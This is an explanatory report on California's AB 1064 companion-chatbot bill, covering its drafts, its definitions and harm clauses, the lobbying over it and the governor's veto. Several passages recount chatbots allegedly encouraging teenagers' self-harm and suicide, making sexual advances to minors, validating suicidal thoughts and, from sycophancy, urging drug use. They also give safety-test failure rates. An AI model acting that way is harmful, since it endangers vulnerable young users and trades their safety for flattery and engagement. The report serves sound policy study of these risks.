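# California's AB 1064 (the LEAD for Kids Act) and Governor Newsom's 2025 veto

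## Why the bill was written, and how it shrank from a regulatory system to a single prohibition

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was a 2025 California bill that would have barred companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan authored the bill. Its sponsor, which in California means an outside group that proposes a bill or formally backs it, was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October.

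### What companion chatbots are

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language and can sustain something like a personal relationship with its user. Two prominent services in early 2025 were Replika, with more than 30 million users, and Character.AI, with more than 28 million monthly users. Both figures come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), a staff analysis of an early draft of the bill. Replika gives each user a character that develops over time. Character.AI offers a catalogue of mostly user-made characters, including celebrities, figures from films, language tutors, and characters that offer help with mental health. In September 2024, the average user of the Character.AI app spent 93 minutes a day talking to a chatbot, 18 minutes more than the average TikTok user spent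 on TikTok.

The relationship depends on a few design features that reinforce one another. A persona (a fixed name, manner and backstory) makes the replies sound as if they come from the same person each time. Memory lets the software store what a user typed and use it in later sessions, so a teenager who complained about a parent on Monday can be asked about that parent on Tuesday. Some products also ask such questions unprompted, or send a message while the user is away. This brings the user back and prompts them to disclose more, which the software can then store.

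Legislators described most of this in the findings that open the final bill, which the news organisation CalMatters published with the earlier versions in *AB 1064* (2025). They added that constant availability and affirmation create attachments faster than human friendship does, and that safety measures weaken over long conversations. These findings are the Legislature's own declarations. Legislators referred to research and industry statements to support the claim about safety measures, but didn't identify them.

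Another factor is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Governor's Veto* (2025), the Assembly's last analysis of the bill, by committee consultant Josh Tosney, traces it to reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for preferred replies. People tend to like agreement, so a model rewarded for short-term approval learns to agree. The analysis cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot urged a fictional man, who was trying to give up methamphetamine, to take some so he could get through his working week. One constructed scenario doesn't establish how often such replies occur, but it illustrates why sycophancy is dangerous to a user who is already in trouble.

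General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, though not offered mainly for companionship, can also remember a user, keep up a steady tone and ask after the user's feelings. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in its *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), quoted a report by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that early testers of its GPT-4o model had used language suggesting a bond with it. The committee also quoted two researchers who had analysed a million ChatGPT conversation logs and found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after release because the chatbot had become too flattering.

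### The evidence legislators had

Much of the bill's urgency came from three lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a federal court in Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*) after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleges that a character he had created on the service made sexual advances to him and encouraged him to take his life, and that nobody warned her of his suicidal thoughts.

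*A.F. v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Texas that December, concerns a 17-year-old boy with autism. According to his parents, he withdrew from his family, lost about 20 pounds and began to cut himself within six months. They allege that characters on the service presented self-harm as normal and, after the parents limited his screen time, expressed sympathy for violence against parents.

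*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the press reported in late August 2025, involves ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. The suit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods before he died by suicide.

All of this is the plaintiffs' account. In October 2025, after the veto, Tosney described the Garcia case as pending, reported the other two as allegations, and cited no judgment in any of them. The Legislature was less careful, because its findings open by stating that companion chatbots "have already caused documented harms", including suicide, even though they use "allegedly" in the paragraphs on Garcia and Raine.

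Most of the figures on how many teenagers use such products came from the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media. In a letter reprinted in *Governor's Veto*, a coalition that included the group wrote that by May 2025 nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. The coalition also wrote that about one in three used them for social or relational purposes, and that roughly a third of users reported negative experiences, among which it counted confiding a serious matter to a chatbot instead of a person. The letter gives no sample size, question wording or definition of an AI companion.

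James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said in a press release on the Senate vote that three in four teenagers "use AI companions" (Common Sense Media, 2025), but that figure counts teenagers who have tried one. In February 2025, the Minnesota Attorney General had reported that only roughly half of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, 24 per cent of them at least weekly and 11 per cent daily. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so they cannot have more users than chatbots as a whole. The two surveys must have differed in date, sample or wording, and neither number is safe to quote without knowing how.

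Lawsuits and surveys cannot settle whether chatbots cause distress among teenagers. A complaint presents the conversations that one side's lawyers selected, and it cannot establish what would have happened to the same child without the chatbot. A survey taken at one moment cannot show the direction of any effect. Lonely or depressed teenagers may seek out companion chatbots more than others do, in which case distress and heavy use would be correlated even if the chatbots had no effect.

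Industry opponents told the Assembly in April 2025 that no study had directly examined the link between chatbot use and adolescent mental health problems. The lack of studies also meant that chatbots had not been shown to be harmless. The opponents also pointed to an experiment in which schoolchildren discussed books with a chatbot designed to seem humanlike. The children felt a social connection to it and valued the reading activity more than a control group did.

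The lawsuits are much better evidence for a narrower claim about what these products could do. If the transcripts in the complaints are authentic, the products could generate sexual content or encouragement of self-harm in conversation with a child. Common Sense Media reported that its own tests of Meta AI, Character.AI and others had easily produced harmful sexual content and dangerous advice. The final bill depended on this narrower claim, because its test was what a chatbot could foreseeably do to a child, regardless of the average effect on children.

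### The April draft: a regulator on the European model

Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *AB 1064* (2025), lists eight versions of the bill between 20 February and 15 September 2025. In April it was a general scheme for AI and children that included chatbots. It applied to any "covered product", meaning an AI system that children were highly likely to use, that processed a child's personal information, or that was applied directly to a child. It covered school admissions software and targeted advertising as well as chatbots such as Character.AI.

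Bauer-Kahan took the structure from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans the worst. A LEAD for Kids Standards Board of nine members would have written the Californian equivalent by 1 January 2028. The board was to weigh the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm against expected benefit, and to sort products accordingly:

- prohibited risk, where the costs likely outweigh the benefits
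- high risk, where the benefits may outweigh the costs
- moderate risk, where the benefits reasonably outweigh the costs
- low risk, with few foreseeable harms or none

The draft itself named some of the prohibited products, including companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt mental health therapy, cause a harmful ongoing emotional attachment, or manipulate a child into harmful behaviour. It also prohibited systems that gave children a "social score" based on their behaviour or personal characteristics, most uses of children's biometric data, emotion detection outside medicine, and the collection of images of children's faces from the internet without parental consent. The ban on emotion detection covered children in every setting, which went further than the draft's European model, which bans the practice in workplaces and schools.

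A company whose chatbot talked to children would have had mostly administrative duties. By 1 July 2028 it would have had to enter the product in a public registry, submit a risk assessment and publish a label explaining what the product did and how risky it was. Independent auditors would have examined the product periodically, and the company would have had to report incidents of harm. If the chatbot fell into the prohibited class, the company would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using it. A product necessary for a child's health or safety, however, would have moved down to the high-risk class. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the bill did not actually ban any AI product.

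### The May draft: product bans in place of a board

AB 1064 lost its board on 23 May, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee went through its suspense file, the list of bills it holds because they would cost the state money, and ruled on 666 of them in one sitting. The chair, Buffy Wicks, opened by warning that many good bills would fail because of the budget. She said California was not in a year for "developing new offices, new agencies, new departments", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). According to the committee's *Suspense File* (2025), AB 1064 passed with amendments from Bauer-Kahan that dropped the board and placed rules directly on chatbots and on products that gather data about children.

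Common Sense Media and its ally Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, later attributed these amendments to the state's fiscal challenges, and the committee's other decisions that day support this explanation. It also removed a State Lifelines Council from a disaster bill and a task force from a bill on wildfire smoke. Budget concerns are enough to explain the loss of the board. The registry, labels, audits and four risk levels were lost with it, since they all needed an agency to run them.

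With no regulator left to weigh harms against benefits, the statute itself had to specify which products to prohibit. Bauer-Kahan therefore made the April list of prohibited products the whole of the bill. The text of 23 May, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1064* (2025), redefined "covered product" to mean only the companion chatbots and the scoring, biometric, emotion-detecting and face-scraping systems on that list. The bill no longer covered school assessment software or targeted advertising.

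The same amendment that shrank the bill made the remaining rule stricter. A developer could not produce a covered product intended for children, and if it built one for adults, it had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using it. The amendment also removed both the health and safety exception and the wait until 2028 for a board's regulations.

The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media (2025), welcomed the Assembly's passage of this version by announcing that the bill "would ban AI companions for minors". That overstated the text, which covered only chatbots that could foreseeably do one of three harmful things, and gave opponents a description they could use against the bill. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025) shows that the Computer & Communications Industry Association and its allies remained opposed after the amendments.

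Further cuts followed in the Senate. In July, in response to industry objections, Bauer-Kahan agreed to limit the ban on scraping children's faces to developers who knew that the face was a child's. The earlier wording had also covered developers who should have known. She also dropped the clauses that required consent before a company trained a covered product on a child's personal information. However, a separate, stricter clause from the May draft stayed in the bill until September. It banned such training outright if a company did it knowingly or recklessly.

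### The September amendments: companion chatbots alone

The Senate cut the bill to its final form on 5 September, days before the last votes. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the amendments removed the restriction on training data, the protections for whistleblowers and the category of covered products, which had included social scoring, biometrics and emotion detection. The amended bill contained one prohibition, on making companion chatbots available to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of any of the listed harms.

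The sponsor's coalition again attributed the deletions to the state's finances. Tosney's explanation, that the deleted provisions had "raised opposition concerns", is more convincing. Once the board was removed, the bill cost the state little to administer. The Department of Justice estimated its own costs at about $500,000 or less. New lawsuits would have added an unknown cost for the courts, but the September text kept the right to sue. Industry groups had complained all summer about the training rule, arguing that nobody can review each item in data gathered at the scale of the internet and that courts might treat bulk collection as reckless.

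The same amendments widened the bill in one respect. A week earlier, the Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), had recorded a definition under which a system counted as a companion chatbot only if it maintained a persona offering friendship, romance or sex, or claimed to provide therapy. That definition would probably not have covered ChatGPT in its ordinary form. The September text dropped the persona requirement and borrowed a definition from a New York law, one based on memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue. Tosney wrote that this definition covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, and gave the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case as his example.

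He gave uniformity with New York as the reason for the change. The timing suggests that the Raine case influenced it too. *The New York Times* had reported the case on 26 August, and the new findings cited it by name. Support for the bill was also growing, from seven organisations on 29 August to 23 on 8 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

The list of harms also changed, dropping harmful emotional attachment, which had been in every draft since April. Bauer-Kahan's own page on the bill, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, still named harmful attachment as a target when it invited readers to contact the Governor. It also said the bill was "not going after" the benefits of chatbots for learning. That assurance fit the earlier version, which dealt with artificial friends, better than the later one, whose definition could include a chatbot that a pupil used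 for homework.

Narrowing the bill brought in votes. The Assembly had passed the May version by 59 to 12 on 2 June. The Senate passed the September text by 31 to 6 on 10 September, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes the next day by 60 to 8. Three Assembly members switched from no in June to yes in September, including Diane Dixon, who had opposed the bill in all three Assembly committees that heard it. Both September votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but on 22 January 2026 the Assembly struck the veto from its file without overriding it.

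## What the final bill would have required

The final bill's one prohibition barred operators from making a companion chatbot available to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six listed behaviours. The rest of the bill mostly defined the prohibition's terms and provided for its enforcement. *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text.

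The bill defined an operator as any person, business, or state or local agency that made a companion chatbot available to users. A school district that gave its pupils such a chatbot could therefore have been an operator, but a company that only supplied the underlying language model to other businesses probably would not have been. The bill defined a child as any California resident under 18.

### Which chatbots the bill covered

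Under the bill, a companion chatbot was a generative AI system that simulated a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of the following:

- retaining information about earlier interactions or sessions, and about the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that went beyond a direct response to the user
- sustaining a continuing dialogue on matters personal to the user

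A chatbot that did only two of these things fell outside the bill, however badly it behaved towards a child, so a company could have avoided the bill by removing one feature. Memory is the easiest to remove, because products usually keep saved information in a separate store that engineers can switch off for some users. Emotional questions are harder to prevent, because the model generates them in the same way as everything else it writes.

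*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a comparison of state and federal bills, classifies this definition as behaviour-based because it depends on what a chatbot does. It classifies SB 243, the law that Newsom signed instead, as capability-based because it covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. SB 243 has no conditions about memory or unprompted questions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes its definition as slightly broader than the New York one that AB 1064 borrowed. AB 1064's prohibition did depend on capability, so a company whose chatbot met the bill's definition would then have had to consider what the chatbot was capable of doing to determine whether it could let children use it.

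The bill excluded customer service systems, systems that businesses used only internally, and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Because of the word "solely," a general-purpose chatbot that people also use for conversation would not have qualified for the last exclusion. The bill had no exclusion for education, and it lacked SB 243's exemptions for stand-alone voice assistants and certain video game characters.

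### The six behaviours

To be available to children, a companion chatbot had to be not foreseeably capable of any of these:

1. encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
2. offering the child mental health therapy that no licensed or credentialed professional directly supervises, or discouraging the child from turning to a professional or an appropriate adult for help
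3. encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity, including the creation of child sexual abuse material
4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
5. putting validation of what the user believes, prefers or wants ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
6. optimising engagement in a way that overrode the safeguards against the other five

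The sexual clause reads in full: "Engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child." It applied to text as well as images, but the bill did not define "erotic" or "sexually explicit". Romance without sex was not on the bill's list. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports that parents and experts also distinguished romance from sexual content, but varied their limits by age. They accepted crushes and flirting for children of 12 or 13, thought kissing or suggestive themes suitable only for older teenagers, and rejected sexually explicit exchanges for all minors. AB 1064 had one rule for everyone under 18, and it is unclear whether a suggestive scene with a 17-year-old would have counted as erotic.

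Other clauses were just as open to interpretation. The self-harm clause might not have covered a chatbot that gave a suicidal child dangerous factual information without encouraging self-harm. The bill also did not define "therapy", which could arguably include offering a breathing exercise to a teenager who describes a panic attack.

The sycophancy clause was the broadest. Read literally, it would have disqualified a chatbot that could foreseeably put a child's preferences ahead of accuracy even once, on a trivial subject. Tosney summarised it in *Governor's Veto* as a ban on "excessive sycophancy", but the clause does not contain "excessive" or any similar limit. The engagement clause added little, because it applied only where pursuing engagement overrode one of the other safeguards, and a chatbot that could foreseeably do that would usually have failed another clause already.

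### The meaning of "not foreseeably capable"

An operator would have broken the law by offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably do any of the listed things, whether or not it had done so. The Attorney General could therefore have sued before any child was harmed, using evidence such as a company's internal test results or published research. A single bad reply would have been evidence of a violation rather than a violation in itself.

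The bill required no licence, test or certificate before release, and companies would not have had to show any agency that their chatbots were safe. Each company would have judged for itself whether its chatbot met the bill's standard, and defended that judgement if somebody sued. People often described the bill as requiring companies to show that their chatbots were safe, which is only loosely right. CalMatters (2025), for example, wrote that the bill would not allow chatbots "without tech companies showing" that they met the standard. The bill also did not specify who would have to prove what in court. A plaintiff normally has to prove a violation, but a court might have treated the words after "unless" as an exception for the company to prove.

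Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, made the bill sound milder than it was. It described a limit on offering chatbots to children "unless they have guardrails to protect against harm". A company whose guardrails regularly failed could have met that description and still violated the bill's terms.

Legislators also did not specify who had to be able to foresee the behaviour, or when. Because a company makes a chatbot available continuously, its legal position could have changed after release. A failure that nobody expected in January becomes foreseeable once a parent reports it in February. If the company had left the chatbot unchanged, it would have found it much harder to argue in March that the failure was unforeseeable.

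### Age and remedies

Before 1 January 2027, the bill would have treated a user as a child only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was one. From that date, every user would have counted as a child unless the operator had "reasonably determined" otherwise. Legislators took this rule from SB 976, a 2024 California law on addictive feeds. A court had blocked that law by September 2025, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted.

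Actual knowledge is hard to apply to software. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user recounts telling a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, after which it continued to use sexual language. The company's software had received the information, but perhaps no employee had seen it, and the bill did not specify whether that counted as actual knowledge. A date of birth on the account would have been much clearer evidence that the company knew the user's age.

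The 2027 rule would have required operators to judge each user's age, by a method of their choice. Terms of service that merely excluded minors would hardly have met this requirement. According to *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of six romantic AI platforms, Replika and Nomi state that they are for adults but describe no way of detecting children. A self-declared age might not have been enough either. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that users could easily sign up with a false age.

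The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 for each violation, a court order and legal fees. The bill did not define how to count violations, so a court would have had to decide. Treating each chatbot offered to the public as one violation would have made the penalty trivial for a large company. Counting by child would have meant $250 million for 10,000 child users, and counting by conversation would have produced far larger sums. The prohibition applied to making a chatbot available "to a child", which suggests counting by child.

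The private right of action was narrower, because only a child who had suffered actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued. They could have sought actual damages, punitive damages, legal costs and a court order. The bill set no upper limit on punitive damages, which a court adds to punish a defendant.

### Three products under the bill

A homework tutor that keeps nothing once a session ends lacks the memory that the definition required, so the bill would not have applied to it, regardless of the six behaviours. The one doubt comes from the phrase "prior interactions or user sessions". Every chatbot refers back to earlier messages in the same conversation, and if each exchange of messages is an "interaction", the tutor has a kind of memory. But this reading seems strained, because the definition also required stored preferences and a purpose of keeping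 the user engaged.

A tutor with memory is harder to classify. Loesel (2025), in *California's Chatbot Law is a Technical Fantasy*, imagined one that recalls a pupil's trouble with algebra and asks whether she feels confident about a test. That tutor would meet the bill's memory criterion and arguably the one on emotional questions. Whether it would also sustain a dialogue on personal matters depends on whether algebra counts as a personal matter.

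The bill is more likely to cover a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and asks how they feel. If the chatbot also carries on personal conversations, it meets the whole definition, and Tosney read the bill as covering such products. The clauses on self-harm, therapy and sycophancy matter most for these chatbots, because teenagers talk to them about personal problems as well as using them for essays.

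It is unclear how much emotional questioning makes a chatbot a companion. If a pupil types that she has failed an exam and the chatbot asks how she is coping, the question may be a direct response to her message, in which case it doesn't count toward the definition. The definition also refers to a relationship with "a user", so the same chatbot might be a companion to a lonely teenager who talks to it every night but only a tool to her brother. The operator could have avoided the problem by switching off memory on children's accounts, but that would have made the product less useful to them.

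A romantic role-play app would have fallen under the bill because memory, emotional questions and personal conversation are what it sells. An app that offers erotic conversation is capable of it on any reading of "foreseeably", so the sexual clause would have required the operator to keep children out. Character.AI, which offers much besides romance, chose to do so after several lawsuits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records that the company announced a ban on users under 18, along with age verification. A version for teenagers that permits romance but filters out sex is harder to judge. Its legality would have depended on how often the filter failed and whether the app put flattering its users ahead of their safety.

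### Whether any language model could pass

A language model builds its replies by choosing among possible next words according to their probabilities. Developers can make a harmful reply very unlikely, but they have no way to make it impossible. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in an average of one conversation out of 100,000, and children have a million conversations with it, it will do so in about ten of them, and the chance that it never will is less than one in 20,000. Long conversations make harmful replies harder to prevent because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, as the Legislature declared in the bill's findings.

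Legislators had tests showing that failures occurred, but not how often. Common Sense Media, working with Stanford researchers, assessed Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and published a separate assessment of Meta AI. Its fact sheet for the bill doesn't include the number of conversations or a failure rate, so legislators could not use it to compare products or tell whether a company had nearly solved the problem.

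The largest later study to report rates, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which used 106 scenarios on topics such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges, and another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. Each chatbot went through the scenarios once without special instructions and once with instructions saying that the user was a teenager and that safety came first.

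The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the applicable criteria without the instruction and 24.9 per cent with it. Failures to keep romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26 to 5 per cent. With the instruction, overall failure rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for the best chatbot to 43.6 per cent for the worst.

These figures do not measure how often the chatbots would have violated AB 1064. Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so the chance of failure in a single conversation is lower. They also counted omissions. In 52 per cent of the relevant cases, the chatbots did not respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk, and the instruction made no difference. That is a serious weakness, but the bill prohibited encouraging self-harm, not failing to notice it. The figure for romantic and sexual boundaries is closer to the bill's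 terms, but it includes romance that the bill would have allowed.

The therapy clause looks harder to satisfy. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 500 single prompts and found overall failure rates from 2.3 to 58 per cent. Most of the prompts came from imagined adults who wanted to exploit children, so the overall rates have little bearing on AB 1064. Only four of the twelve categories used prompts written as if by a child. Claude Fable 5, the best model overall, failed on 26 per cent of the prompts about using a chatbot in place of a therapist. On the prompts about emotional dependency, it failed 17 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.5.

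Both teams tested models through developer interfaces. Consumer apps may add filters and age settings, so they could do better. There is evidence that consumer apps fail too, but it doesn't show how often. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about conversations with accounts registered to children. Their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, lists parents' reports of chatbots with adult personas that pursued romances and simulated sex with children. If those reports are accurate, the companies could not easily have claimed that they didn't know the users' ages.

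Whether such results would have disqualified every chatbot depends on what "foreseeably" means. If it covers any failure that somebody could imagine, no current language model passes. Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued that each bad output would become proof after the fact that the developer should have foreseen it. This argument goes too far, because if every capability were foreseeable, the word would add nothing to the sentence, and courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant.

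A less strict reading comes from product liability law, where a danger is foreseeable if a reasonable manufacturer would take it into account when designing the product. This excludes freak accidents and very contrived misuse. The bill's findings give this reading some support because they condemn chatbots that lack "adequate safety protections", and protections can be adequate without being perfect. Under this reading, the bill might have allowed a chatbot that produced sexual content only after an expert had spent days trying to extract it.

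The analogy to product liability is of limited help to companies, because foreseeability is usually only part of the question in those cases. Courts also tend to weigh the danger against the product's usefulness and the cost of a safer design. The April draft gave its standards board a similar task, but the final bill had no such step and no defence for a company that had taken reasonable measures. A company that knew its chatbot crossed sexual boundaries in a small but steady share of tests would have had difficulty arguing that the next failure was unforeseeable, however much it had spent on prevention.

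On the milder reading, a careful operator had some chance of satisfying the sexual and self-harm clauses, where failures can become rare and unusual. The sycophancy clause would have been harder to satisfy, because the way developers train these models commonly produces flattery and the bill set no threshold for it. For a general-purpose chatbot, switching off memory for children would have been a safer plan than trying to pass the test.

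## The arguments for and against, the veto, and the law signed instead

Supporters of AB 1064 expected companies to make their chatbots safe enough to keep offering them to children, while opponents expected companies to bar children from using them. Newsom gave the same fear as the opponents as his reason for vetoing the bill.

### The two sides and their spending

By 22 September 2025, nearly 70 organisations wanted Newsom to sign the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). They included the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the California Catholic Conference. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would have enforced the bill, also supported it.

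The opponents were mostly trade associations: TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); the California Chamber of Commerce; and Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help fund. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator, also opposed the bill.

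The most detailed count of the money comes from a journalist at Tech Policy Press, Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. He took these figures from state disclosure filings for the first half of 2025:

| Group | Position on AB 1064 | Lobbying, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Opposed | nearly $200,000 |
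| CCIA | Opposed | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Opposed | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Sponsor | over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | Supported | $1,500 |

These four opponents outspent the two supporters by about five to one, but the sums cover every bill each group worked on. The figures also end before the summer, when lobbying on AB 1064 was probably heaviest. Lima-Strong found in Meta's library of political ads that the American Innovators Network had spent more than $50,000 on ads about Californian politics in three months. Over two dozen of its 90-odd ads attacked AB 1064. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on ads against the bill.

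Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Documented spending totals less than $600,000, much of it for other bills. Later filings and spending by individual companies could raise the total, but Common Sense Media published no figures of its own with the claim.

### Whether the definition covered every chatbot

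Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), a letter to Newsom on behalf of five associations, addressed the definition's three conditions. CCIA wrote that most chatbots retain context and that most will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. It added that a chatbot that asks whether a user needs anything is asking about a desire, and that a desire can count as an emotion.

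That last step is weak because the condition would exclude almost nothing if every offer of help counted as an emotional question. CCIA's better example was a chatbot that prompts children to keep a journal about their feelings. It does ask unprompted questions about emotions, and mental health professionals often recommend journaling.

Supporters did not deny that the bill could cover general-purpose chatbots. They defended this in their letter in *Governor's Veto*, arguing that companion features often appear in products not meant for companionship, where children may take the replies as authoritative personal guidance.

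The industry's positions suggest that the definition was not its main problem. CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to support SB 243, which also has a broad definition but attaches light duties to it. TechNet, however, which opposed both bills, complained that SB 243 still covered general-purpose models, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*.

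### Santa Claus, the sick parent and weight loss

The opponents' best example concerned the clause against putting validating a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. In a letter led by CCIA, they imagined a seven-year-old asking ChatGPT whether Santa Claus is real. A chatbot that says yes puts the child's belief ahead of the facts, and the clause had no exception for harmless cases. Limiting the clause to excessive or dangerous validation would have resolved this problem.

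The other two examples are less convincing. The letter asked whether a chatbot should "coldly" give an accurate answer to a child who wants to know if a sick parent will die. The bill did not require that. A chatbot can say that it doesn't know and suggest talking to a relative or doctor, without validating anything false.

The weight-loss example concerned a different clause, on encouraging disordered eating. Opponents argued that ordinary dietary advice might encourage disordered eating in a user who already had a disorder, which the chatbot could not detect unless the user disclosed it. But answering a general question about healthy food is not encouragement in the usual sense. The opponents' argument is weaker when a teenager asks for a starvation diet, because the danger is clear from the request itself.

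*California's next AI chatbots fight*, from Axios, reported that some critics also said the bill would have required factually accurate replies and made companies and regulators the judges of truth. This overstated the clause, which covered chatbots that put the user's wishes ahead of accuracy, not ordinary mistakes such as getting a date wrong.

### Whether companies would shut children out

Opponents predicted that the bill's definition, test and penalties would together lead companies to stop offering minors personalised and general-purpose chatbots. They said pupils would then lose tools for tutoring, translation and language learning. TechNet warned in advertisements that teachers would be unable to prepare students for the future.

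Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. This was true of any tool that failed at least one of the definition's three conditions, which would include most translation software. CCIA acknowledged that a chatbot "explicitly configured to retain no context" would not meet the memory condition, so companies could have offered children a version like that instead of excluding them. Neither side offered evidence of which option companies would choose, such as a survey of operators or an estimate of what a separate version for children would cost.

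### Private lawsuits

CCIA argued that any private right of action encourages lawyers to stretch a law's wording, especially in a new field. AB 1064 would have limited this risk by allowing suits only on behalf of children whom a violation had actually harmed, so a family could not have sued over a harmless answer about Santa Claus.

SB 243 is in some ways easier to sue under. Anyone, adult or child, who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. AB 1064 set no minimum award but allowed punitive damages, which SB 243 does not list. A company would therefore have faced more risk under AB 1064 from a single case of serious harm to a child, while SB 243 gives people more reason to bring many small claims. The American Innovators Network objected to the provisions in both bills that allow lawsuits.

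### The First Amendment

CCIA also argued that the bill was probably unconstitutional because the First Amendment protects children's right to receive speech, as it does adults'. It cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. CCIA argued that the same reasoning prevents a state from blocking teenagers' access to a wide range of speech by chatbots.

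The fullest reply came after the veto, in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Josh Tosney's analysis of a later chatbot bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chairs. Tosney argued that constitutional protection belongs to people. He wrote that people choose the message in a corporation's statement, but a language model generates its text piece by piece, and its developers do not decide the result in advance.

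To support his argument, Tosney cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts. Barrett suggested that technology can weaken the connection between what software does and a person's right to free speech. Tosney also cited the *Garcia* case, in which a judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence in 2025 and let the suit proceed under product liability law.

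Neither opinion settles the question. A concurring opinion does not bind other courts, and the parties in *Garcia* have since settled, so no higher court will review the judge's ruling. Tosney's main argument also concerns speakers' rights, whereas CCIA relied on listeners' rights. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor whom Tosney quoted at length, accepted that restrictions on AI speech "might violate the rights of human beings". Tosney answered only that courts might not find that children's right to information covers text that a machine generates to keep them engaged.

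A court would probably have treated some clauses of AB 1064 more favorably than others. States have more freedom to keep sexual material from minors than violent material, and *Brown* did not change that. The sycophancy clause would have been harder to defend because it depended on whether a statement was accurate. The breadth of the ban would also have helped CCIA, since the bill withheld an entire chatbot, including its lawful conversation, because of what might appear in a small part of its replies.

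### Errors in CCIA's letter

CCIA sent its letter requesting a veto on 19 September, two weeks after the last amendments, but parts of the letter described an earlier version of the bill. CCIA objected to a limit on chatbots "intended to be used" by children, and warned that developers of technical support chatbots would be presumed to intend them for children unless they explicitly excluded children. The final text, as AGORA reproduces it, does not depend on intention, and it excludes customer service systems and systems solely designed and marketed for technical assistance. CCIA had welcomed the customer service exclusion earlier in the same letter.

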